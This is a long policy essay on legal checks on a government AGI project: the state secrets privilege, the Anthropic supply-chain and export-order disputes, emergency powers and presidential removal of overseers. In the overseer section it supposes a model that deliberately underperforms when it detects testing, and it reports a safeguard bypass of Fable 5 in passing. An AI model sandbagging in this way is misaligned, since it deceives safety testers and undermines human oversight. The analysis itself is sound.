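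The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described crew mistakes and a failure to fit heat shields that would have reduced the risk of an engine fire, but revealed nothing important about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have worried about revealing how the B-29 worked early in the Cold War. Even on that generous reading, the government had withheld proof of its own negligence, and no judge had checked whether it could release part of the report.

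The state secrets privilege removes evidence from a lawsuit but need not end it. A judge will dismiss the case if the plaintiff cannot prove her claim without the secrets or the defendant would need them for a valid defence. In 2004 the Treasury accidentally gave an Islamic charity in Oregon a classified document that, the charity said, proved the government had listened to its calls. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that the charity could not use the document, or its members' memories of it, to establish standing to sue. A trial judge later found for the charity using only public evidence, but the appeals court overturned that judgement in 2012 because the law did not allow such a claim for damages against the government.

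Two Supreme Court decisions in March 2022 strengthened the privilege. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his torture. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had held him in Poland, and this was widely known. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the contractors could not confirm it, because confirmation from insiders could damage the CIA's relations with foreign intelligence services. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men from California alleged that an informant had spied on them because of their religion. They relied on a surveillance law that lets a judge examine secret evidence in private. The Court ruled unanimously that this law did not displace the privilege, and sent the case back to the lower courts 11 years after it began.

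The Trump administration claimed the state secrets privilege in March 2025 after flying Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador. Judge James Boasberg had asked when the planes left so that he could determine whether officials had disobeyed his order to turn them around. The Justice Department refused to tell even him, although flight-tracking websites had followed the planes. In April the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's order, ruling that the men should have sued in a different place and by a different procedure, without deciding whether the privilege applied. The administration claimed the privilege again in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. In both cases, the secrecy claims made it harder for judges to find out whether the government was obeying their orders.

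In *Reynolds*, the evidence was an accident report, which a judge could have read in private in an afternoon. Private review might not be enough for an AGI project, where the evidence might be a log of several million automated decisions that the system's operators can't explain. The judge would need an independent expert with a security clearance, and most people with the right knowledge might work for the project.

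### Second-guessing officials

Even if the judge examined the log and found that the system had rated the accountant a threat, officials could reply that deciding who is a threat is their job. They would probably cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance over his criminal record and past drinking problems. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting whether someone might betray secrets is a judgement for people with the necessary expertise.

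*Egan* concerned whether one board could review security clearance decisions, and the accountant has not asked for a clearance. But government lawyers have cited it in many other security cases. The Court also said that judges are reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could authorize them to review such cases.

Congress could by law require judges in lawsuits over an AGI project to examine disputed records with help from a cleared expert, and let a cleared lawyer argue for the plaintiff. Cleared lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners have handled classified evidence for years. After *Fazaga*, the law would have to displace the state secrets privilege explicitly. A president might still challenge it, because the Court left open whether the privilege comes partly from the Constitution. If it does, Congress might not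 be able to remove it.

### The designation of Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic tested how far judges defer to the government on AI. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it asked to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

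Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the main account of what followed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

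Lin blocked the orders temporarily on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She gave four main reasons:

- The government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The department's own memorandum said that the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Anthropic had no notice of the case against it and no chance to answer before the penalties took effect.
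- The law in her case, passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covert action and not an open refusal of contract terms.
- The department had skipped required steps. The official negotiating the contract wrote the risk assessment, although the rules gave that job to the under-secretary for intelligence. The notices to Congress did not discuss less drastic measures.

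The four-page memorandum also made a technical mistake in warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a tampered future version. Lin was sceptical of that too, partly because the memorandum's author had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation saying they were "very close" to a deal.

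Lin's ruling still allowed the department to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, nevertheless thought she had gone too far. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

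The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Nearly 150 former judges urged the court not to defer to the government simply because it invoked national security, Foretek (2026) reported in *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

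On 25 September the same court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, as ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

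The majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The 2010 law requires an adversary, while the 2018 law covers manipulation by any person. But the judges also differed in how much they trusted the department. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models and found none, while the majority in Washington thought the company's known restrictions were enough to justify concern.

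As a result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgement, which was still in force when the appeals court ruled.

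Anthropic had advantages that the accountant would lack. The president and Hegseth had announced its punishment on social media, so it could easily prove an injury. It could also afford to fight in two courts at once. The government filed the whole record of its decision publicly in Lin's court. If the memorandum had been secret, people outside the government might never have noticed the mistake about how Claude works.

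In another ruling from August 2026, the appeals court in Washington considered an objection by Hesai, a Chinese technology company, to the Pentagon's labelling it a "Chinese military company". According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the appeals court held that, unless there is a particular need for urgency, the government must notify an organisation before calling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The appeals court left the label in place while the government corrected its procedure. The ruling would help the accountant only if some of the evidence against her was unclassified.

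### How long courts have taken in wartime

Courts have sometimes limited the executive during a war, but the time they took varied greatly.

| Case | What the government did | Ruling against it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown* (1952) | Seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War | Supreme Court returned the mills | 8 weeks |
| *Hamdi* (2004) | Held an American citizen without charge as an enemy fighter | Supreme Court required a fair chance to contest the reasons | About 2½ years |
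| *Boumediene* (2008) | Held foreigners at Guantánamo without full access to the courts | Supreme Court upheld their right to challenge detention | Almost 6½ years |
| Anthropic, San Francisco (2026) | Barred a company from federal work | District court blocked the orders temporarily | 27 days |

In *Youngstown* and the Anthropic case, the government acted publicly against companies with money and lawyers. Yaser Hamdi and Lakhdar Boumediene were prisoners, and the government at first argued that courts should have little role in reviewing their detention.

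These rulings matter for an AGI project because judges insisted on reviewing security decisions. In *Hamdi*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state of war "is not a blank check for the President", and Lin used almost the same phrase about national security 22 years later. Eight of the nine justices in *Hamdi* rejected the government's claim that it could hold a citizen indefinitely based on its own account of the facts.

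The delays did harm, though. The government released Hamdi to Saudi Arabia four months after the ruling, on condition that he give up his American citizenship, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. Boumediene left Guantánamo in May 2009, after more than seven years. In 2011 the appeals court in Washington told trial judges to presume that officials had recorded information accurately in their intelligence reports, and prisoners seldom won after that.

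An AGI project might change the balance of power within months. A court could stop a publicly announced order in that time, as Lin did. But the accountant might spend years arguing over standing and evidence before any judge considered whether the system was legal, and by then the project might have replaced that system several times.

### Khaled el-Masri in two courts

The accountant might do better if another country had helped to run the system. Khaled el-Masri's case shows why. Macedonian police took el-Masri, a German citizen, off a bus at the border on 31 December 2003, apparently because his name resembled a suspected terrorist's. They held him in a hotel for 23 days, then handed him to a CIA team at Skopje airport. The team beat and stripped him and flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan. The CIA later realised its mistake and, in May 2004, left him on a roadside in Albania.

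In December 2005, el-Masri filed a lawsuit in Virginia against the former CIA director, George Tenet, and several companies. The government claimed the state secrets privilege, and the judge dismissed the case in May 2006, while acknowledging that el-Masri deserved a remedy if his story was true. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2007. Much of the story was already public, but the court thought neither side could argue the case properly without revealing how the CIA organised and supervised such operations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

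In 2009 el-Masri took Macedonia to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states that have accepted its authority. Macedonia said it had held him briefly and let him go. The court compared his account with flight records and with the findings of German prosecutors and a European inquiry. A former Macedonian interior minister confirmed that the country had handed him over. Because this evidence was strong and Macedonia had not investigated properly, the court expected the government to disprove his account. In December 2012 all 17 judges found Macedonia responsible for his ill-treatment and secret detention, including torture by the CIA team at the airport. They awarded him €60,000.

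Abu Zubaydah, who could not get the CIA contractors' testimony in Washington, also won cases in the same European court, against Poland in 2014 and Lithuania in 2018. In both men's cases, the court could use public evidence that American judges considered too sensitive to confirm. A joint AGI project might therefore give citizens another place to sue. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands are among the founders in Forethought's design, and all answer to the European court. One of them might have to explain there why it had supplied a citizen's data to the project or let the system run on its territory.

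However, the United States, the country most responsible, is outside the European court's jurisdiction, so the judgement required nothing of the CIA. An internal report that the CIA released in 2016 concluded that the agency had no legal justification for holding el-Masri, but the United States prosecuted nobody. El-Masri waited almost nine years for a judgement and until 2018 for Macedonia's apology.

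The comparison shows the effect of having a court outside the responsible government's control more than the effect of shared projects in general. The European court existed before the CIA operation, under a treaty Macedonia had already accepted, but a new AGI body might have no such court above it. If American officials used the system against the accountant without a partner's help, she would also have no European government to sue.

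## What emergency powers would let a president do

Courts usually rule on what a government has already done, so it matters what a president can lawfully do before a judge steps in. Congress passed the main American emergency laws decades ago, with wars and hostile foreign states in mind. These laws would already let a president give a government AGI project priority for chips, or cut foreigners off from an AI company. They would help less with funding a project, and they give a president only weak grounds for seizing a laboratory.

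### What the statutes permit

| Law | What triggers it | What it permits | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president judges an order necessary for national defence; he need not declare an emergency | Putting government orders ahead of other customers', directing scarce materials, and lending or investing to expand production | The president, or Congress by changing the law or letting it expire |
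| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, a term the act does not define | Use of emergency powers in other laws, which he must name | The president, or Congress by passing a law; lapses after a year unless the president renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA, 1977) | A declared emergency over a serious threat that comes largely from abroad | Blocking or regulating dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | As for the National Emergencies Act |

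The Defense Production Act would be the most useful emergency power for building an AGI project. A president could require a chip company to fill the government's order before anyone else's, and wilful refusal is a crime. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy and critical infrastructure. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

The Defense Production Act does not let a president take over a company. Congress included a power to requisition property in 1950 but let it expire in 1953. It is unclear whether a president could use the act to force a laboratory to retrain a model. When Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, he wanted Claude without its restrictions. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted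 Claude was a different product.

A president can invoke IEEPA only in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that arises wholly or substantially outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). He could use it to stop foreign companies from dealing with American AI firms. He might also try to block transactions by an American laboratory with foreign shareholders, because the act covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest". But he may confiscate property only if it is foreign and the country is under attack or at war.

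The National Emergencies Act grants few powers itself, but declaring an emergency under it lets a president use powers in other laws. The Brennan Center counted 123 of these powers in 2018 and, more recently, about 150. Many have nothing to do with AI, but the military construction law might be relevant. It lets the Pentagon build things Congress has not approved if an emergency requires the use of the armed forces. In 2019 Trump's administration used it to move $3.6 billion to a wall on the Mexican border. Congress has since capped such spending at a small fraction of that, far less than a large AI data centre costs.

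The Communications Act also lets a president who proclaims a threat of war close wire communication facilities or put them under government control. This power does not depend on the National Emergencies Act. No court has decided whether a data centre counts as a wire communication facility.

### Why Congress struggles to end an emergency

Under the original National Emergencies Act, a majority in each chamber of Congress could end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ruled out that procedure. The House of Representatives had voted to deport Jagdish Chadha after an immigration judge let him stay, and the Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president. Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to comply with the ruling, and it can now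 end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. In February 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 to end Trump's emergency over the border wall, and in March the Senate agreed, 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

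Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 through a resolution that President Joe Biden signed, but he had already planned to end the emergency a month later. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force because every president since has renewed it.

Party leaders can also prevent a vote. The National Emergencies Act lets members force a vote on ending an emergency, with deadlines counted in calendar days. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that, for the rest of the year's session, days would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergency behind Trump's first tariffs. Members of both parties have sponsored bills that would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A president would then need a majority in both chambers to continue an emergency, whereas now he needs only a third of one chamber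 to sustain his veto of a resolution ending it.

### Seizing an AI laboratory

The main precedent on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman, who had taken over steel mills to prevent a strike. Later judges have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts a president's actions by their relation to the will of Congress.

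- A president who acts with Congress's permission has the most power. An order for chips under the Defense Production Act would normally belong here.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on how urgent the events are. Government lawyers might put the seizure of an AI laboratory here after a serious accident, since no law deals with such seizures by name.
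- A president who defies the will of Congress has the least power. Jackson put the steel seizure here because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes and had declined to authorise takeovers in 1947.

A laboratory's lawyers would argue that its seizure was unlawful, like Truman's seizure of the steel mills. They could point out that Congress let the 1950 requisition power lapse and attached conditions to those that remain. The 1948 conscription law, for example, lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Truman had not met that law's conditions. A better-prepared president might place a lawful order first, wait for the company to refuse, and then claim to be acting with Congress's permission. Judges would have to decide whether a law about plants and materials covers an AI model.

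Even if the laboratory won quickly in court, the ruling might come too late. Truman could return the steel mills after eight weeks much as he had found them, but officials who held an AI laboratory for that long could copy its model weights. A judge who ordered them to delete the copies would struggle to check that they had.

### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs, by six votes to three, with Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissenting. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include a power to tax them, which the Constitution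 gives to Congress.

The ruling would help a laboratory that a president tried to take over under IEEPA, since judges who would not read a power to tax into the word "regulate" might not read a power to seize into it either. It would help less against a ban on foreign access to an AI model, because the act expressly lets the president prohibit transactions. The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were real emergencies.

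The US Supreme Court combined two lawsuits, one brought by five small businesses and 12 states. The businesses could show what the tariffs cost them, which a citizen with a secret threat score could not do. Even so, the decision came more than ten months after Trump announced his worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs, and he announced a replacement tariff under a different law on the day of the ruling.

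### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A president may not need emergency powers to control an AI company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that went only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later the government used ordinary export law to make Anthropic withdraw both.

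*Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) reports that officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to pull the models, citing a national security threat without details. This account relies on one unnamed source, quoted by Axios, who also said that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

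The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the flaw could make a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

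Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation also lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence if its exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Officials can do this by private letter, with immediate effect. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China. Neither provision requires a declared emergency or a vote in Congress. Congress has also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

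The order stretched both provisions. The regulation names particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. It also treated using a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and that the department had long regarded cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on those answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible, partly because answers that helped someone mount a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

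No court had settled the question by the time the order ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than suing. Its customer Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. On 26 June Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing in a letter excerpted by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

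Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, and that Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if it failed to do so. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and a significant amount of computing power. It had already been cooperating on testing, so the order does not explain all of these concessions. But the government got the models withdrawn within hours and new undertakings within 18 days, without first having to defend its reasons to a judge or a committee.

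Under export law, Anthropic received a letter that gave no reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

An export order can stop a company from sharing a model, but it cannot force the company to build a new model or hand over a model's weights. It could have a greater effect on an international project, because if the computers were in the United States, an order might lock British or Dutch researchers out of the system their governments had helped to pay for. A treaty would have to exempt the partners from such orders, and they would still need a way to enforce the exemption, such as their own data centres.

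### Emergency powers in international bodies

International bodies also claim exceptional powers in a crisis, often without a written rule that grants them. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen found that members may later cut these powers back, or the powers may become a permanent part of the organisation's rules, which he calls a ratchet. Much depends on who wins the public argument about whether the measures were proportionate to the threat.

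The World Health Organization (WHO) gained formal emergency powers after acting without clear authority, then faced new constraints after using them. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it advised travellers to avoid affected areas without those governments' consent and publicly criticised China for withholding information, although its rules gave it no clear authority to do either. The outbreak was over within months and most governments approved of the WHO's actions, so in 2005 they changed its rules to let its director-general declare an international health emergency. The WHO first used this power in 2009, over swine flu. The disease was milder than feared, and the WHO had kept secret the names of the experts who advised the director-general. Critics found this especially suspicious because some of the WHO's flu advisers had ties to drug companies, and the WHO had to accept more openness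 about its advisers.

The UN Security Council made concessions more slowly. After the September 2001 attacks, it greatly expanded a blacklist of suspected terrorists, whose assets governments had to freeze without any hearing. In December 2009, it created an ombudsperson's office to examine complaints, after governments objected and the European Union's highest court ruled for one of the people listed, Yassin Kadi.

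Such corrections depend on governments and the public finding out what the organisation did, and on the organisation needing their cooperation. The WHO could only advise, and the Security Council relied on national governments to freeze the money. A body that controlled AGI might be able to enforce its own emergency decisions, and only the body and its members might know about them.

International emergency measures can be as hard to end as American ones. In August 1990 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date, and they lasted until May 2003. Lifting them required a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. International lawyers call this power to block termination a "reverse veto". Congress has faced a similar obstacle to ending emergencies since *Chadha*.

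An AGI treaty could limit emergency powers by making each one expire after a few weeks unless members voted to renew it. The strength of that limit would depend on the voting rule. Under Forethought's Intelsat-style design, renewal would need the consent of six of the nine founders if it counted as a major decision, but the United States could renew the power alone indefinitely if it counted as an ordinary one.

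## Whether independent overseers can be dismissed

Only people with technical skill and access to the system can find out what the AI can do, so judges, legislators and others voting on an emergency must rely on them. Suppose a safety tester discovers, two weeks before the armed forces are due to receive a new model, that it deliberately underperforms whenever it detects a test. Reporting this would delay delivery by months. If the project's director can dismiss both her and the official she reports to, nobody outside the project may ever learn what she found.

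Experts may give in to pressure even if nobody threatens their jobs. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in cold weather because rubber seals might fail. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers, who depended on NASA's business, withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven crew members.

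Congress tried to reduce this kind of pressure in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and judged their safety, so in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The law let the president dismiss the new commission's members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Limiting dismissal to stated reasons is called for-cause protection. It removes one reason for an overseer to keep quiet, though it can't make the overseer honest or competent.

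### From a postmaster to a trade commissioner

The US Constitution provides for how a president appoints senior officials but, apart from impeachment, not for how they can be removed. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court considered President Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. Wilson had not asked for the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required, and the Court struck down that law. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president responsible for carrying out the laws must be able to remove the people who do it for him.

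Nine years later the Court allowed an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts, so Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss its members. It said that an official who could be dismissed at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

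Congress later created dozens of agencies on the FTC's model. Most had several members with long fixed terms, and many capped the number who could belong to one party. In 1988 the Court also upheld protection from being fired without cause for independent counsels, the prosecutors who investigated senior officials under a law Congress passed after Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired.

The Court then began to narrow the exception. In 2010 it struck down protection from dismissal for the members of a board, because the officials who could dismiss them were protected as well. In 2020 and 2021 it struck down protection for the single directors of two agencies. *Humphrey's Executor* still covered commissions with several members, but the Court had undermined its reasoning.

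### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that officials who use it are the president's assistants. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which he considered executive work. He also argued that for-cause protection makes government less accountable. Voters can't remove a trade commissioner, but they can remove a president who is plainly responsible for the commissioner's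 actions. When power is used badly, he wrote, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If several people share executive power, each can blame the others, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. Roberts added that agencies protected from the president often end up serving Congress instead of the public.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that good government needs stability and impartial decisions as well as responsiveness to the president. She quoted the nineteenth-century justice Joseph Story's fear that officials whom a president could freely dismiss would become his "mere tools and creatures". She denied that the FTC had escaped control, pointing out that presidents chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss members who did their jobs badly, and that its priorities had changed with each administration. She also warned that the other safeguards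 depend on members' protection from dismissal without cause, because a president can defeat a rule requiring members from both parties by dismissing everyone from the opposing party. By the time of the ruling, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried that the president would now also control these agencies' power to make rules and judge disputes. Congress had given them that power perhaps because it trusted them to be independent, and it could take the power back only by passing a law, which the president would probably veto. Gorsuch wrote that being answerable to voters is good but "cannot be the only thing".

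Roberts's argument is convincing when voters can see what the government has done. If the FTC lets a company cheat its customers, the customers may notice and blame the president. But voters could not blame a president for ignoring a warning about a secret AI model if they never learned of the warning, and a president in his second term cannot stand for re-election. Roberts's complaint that protected agencies drift towards Congress is also weaker here, since an overseer of a secret AGI project who looked to Congress might be what the public needed. He does have a point about bad overseers, though. If a protected board wrongly blocked an urgent repair to a dangerous model, voters could neither remove its members nor fairly blame the president.

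The decision probably applies well beyond the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely fire members of dozens of commissions at will, and Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among those affected. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers, whom department heads appoint. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the wording was "exceptionally broad" and might give the president direct control over almost all federal employees, so even the safety tester's job might be at risk.

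### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank. Trump had tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denied it, according to PBS News (2026), and sued. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause.

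In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court decided by five votes to four that Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that judges may review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor, and that he must first tell her the charges and let her reply. An exchange of documents might be enough. According to Paul, Weiss's summary of the ruling, the reasons must also be serious enough to suggest that the governor is unfit for her post, and a president's wish for a "more congenial" colleague does not count. The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or would justify her dismissal.

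Rules like these would suit an overseer of AGI. A president who wanted to remove the overseer for an inconvenient report would have to state a reason, and the overseer could contest it in court and keep access to the project until the judge ruled.

Congress probably could not give other overseers the Federal Reserve's protections from dismissal, because the Court relied heavily on history. The First Bank of the United States, which the first Congress created, was responsible for a sound currency, and its directors answered only to private shareholders. A second bank later worked in a similar way. The Court took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and held that the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of these banks. The Congressional Research Service infers that other agencies may also need a precedent from the founding era.

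An AI agency would struggle to find a founding-era precedent for its independence. If judges compared AGI with weapons, the closest early institution would be the War Department, and the first Congress accepted that the president could dismiss its head. Supporters of an independent agency could say that the founders' principle matters more than the subject. The founders knew that politicians might debase the currency for short-term gain, and a president might likewise release an unsafe model before an election. Sotomayor similarly asked why only monetary policy should qualify. However, her side lost in *Slaughter*, and two of the five justices who protected Cook, Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, had ruled against the FTC.

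Congress might instead copy the banks' ownership structure. If the government held only some of the shares in an AGI company, private shareholders could elect directors whom the president could not dismiss. But those directors might have commercial reasons to ignore bad news, and giving them power over the public would invite another lawsuit.

### Watchdogs dismissed in 2025

Trump's second-term dismissals included officials whose main job was to investigate the government. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the one at the Department of Defense. Inspectors general look for waste and abuse inside federal departments. They never had for-cause protection, but the law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. The emails gave only changing priorities as the reason.

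Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. A notice rule can warn Congress that an investigator may be dismissed, but it does little to protect the investigator if Congress does not act.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is closer to what an AGI project would need. Its five members can access classified counter-terrorism programmes, and they report on whether those programmes protect people's rights. The board was at first part of the White House. In 2007 one member, Lanny Davis, resigned after White House officials extensively changed the board's first report, and Congress then made the board independent. In 2014 a majority of members concluded that the National Security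 Agency's collection of telephone records, which Snowden had revealed, had no proper legal basis.

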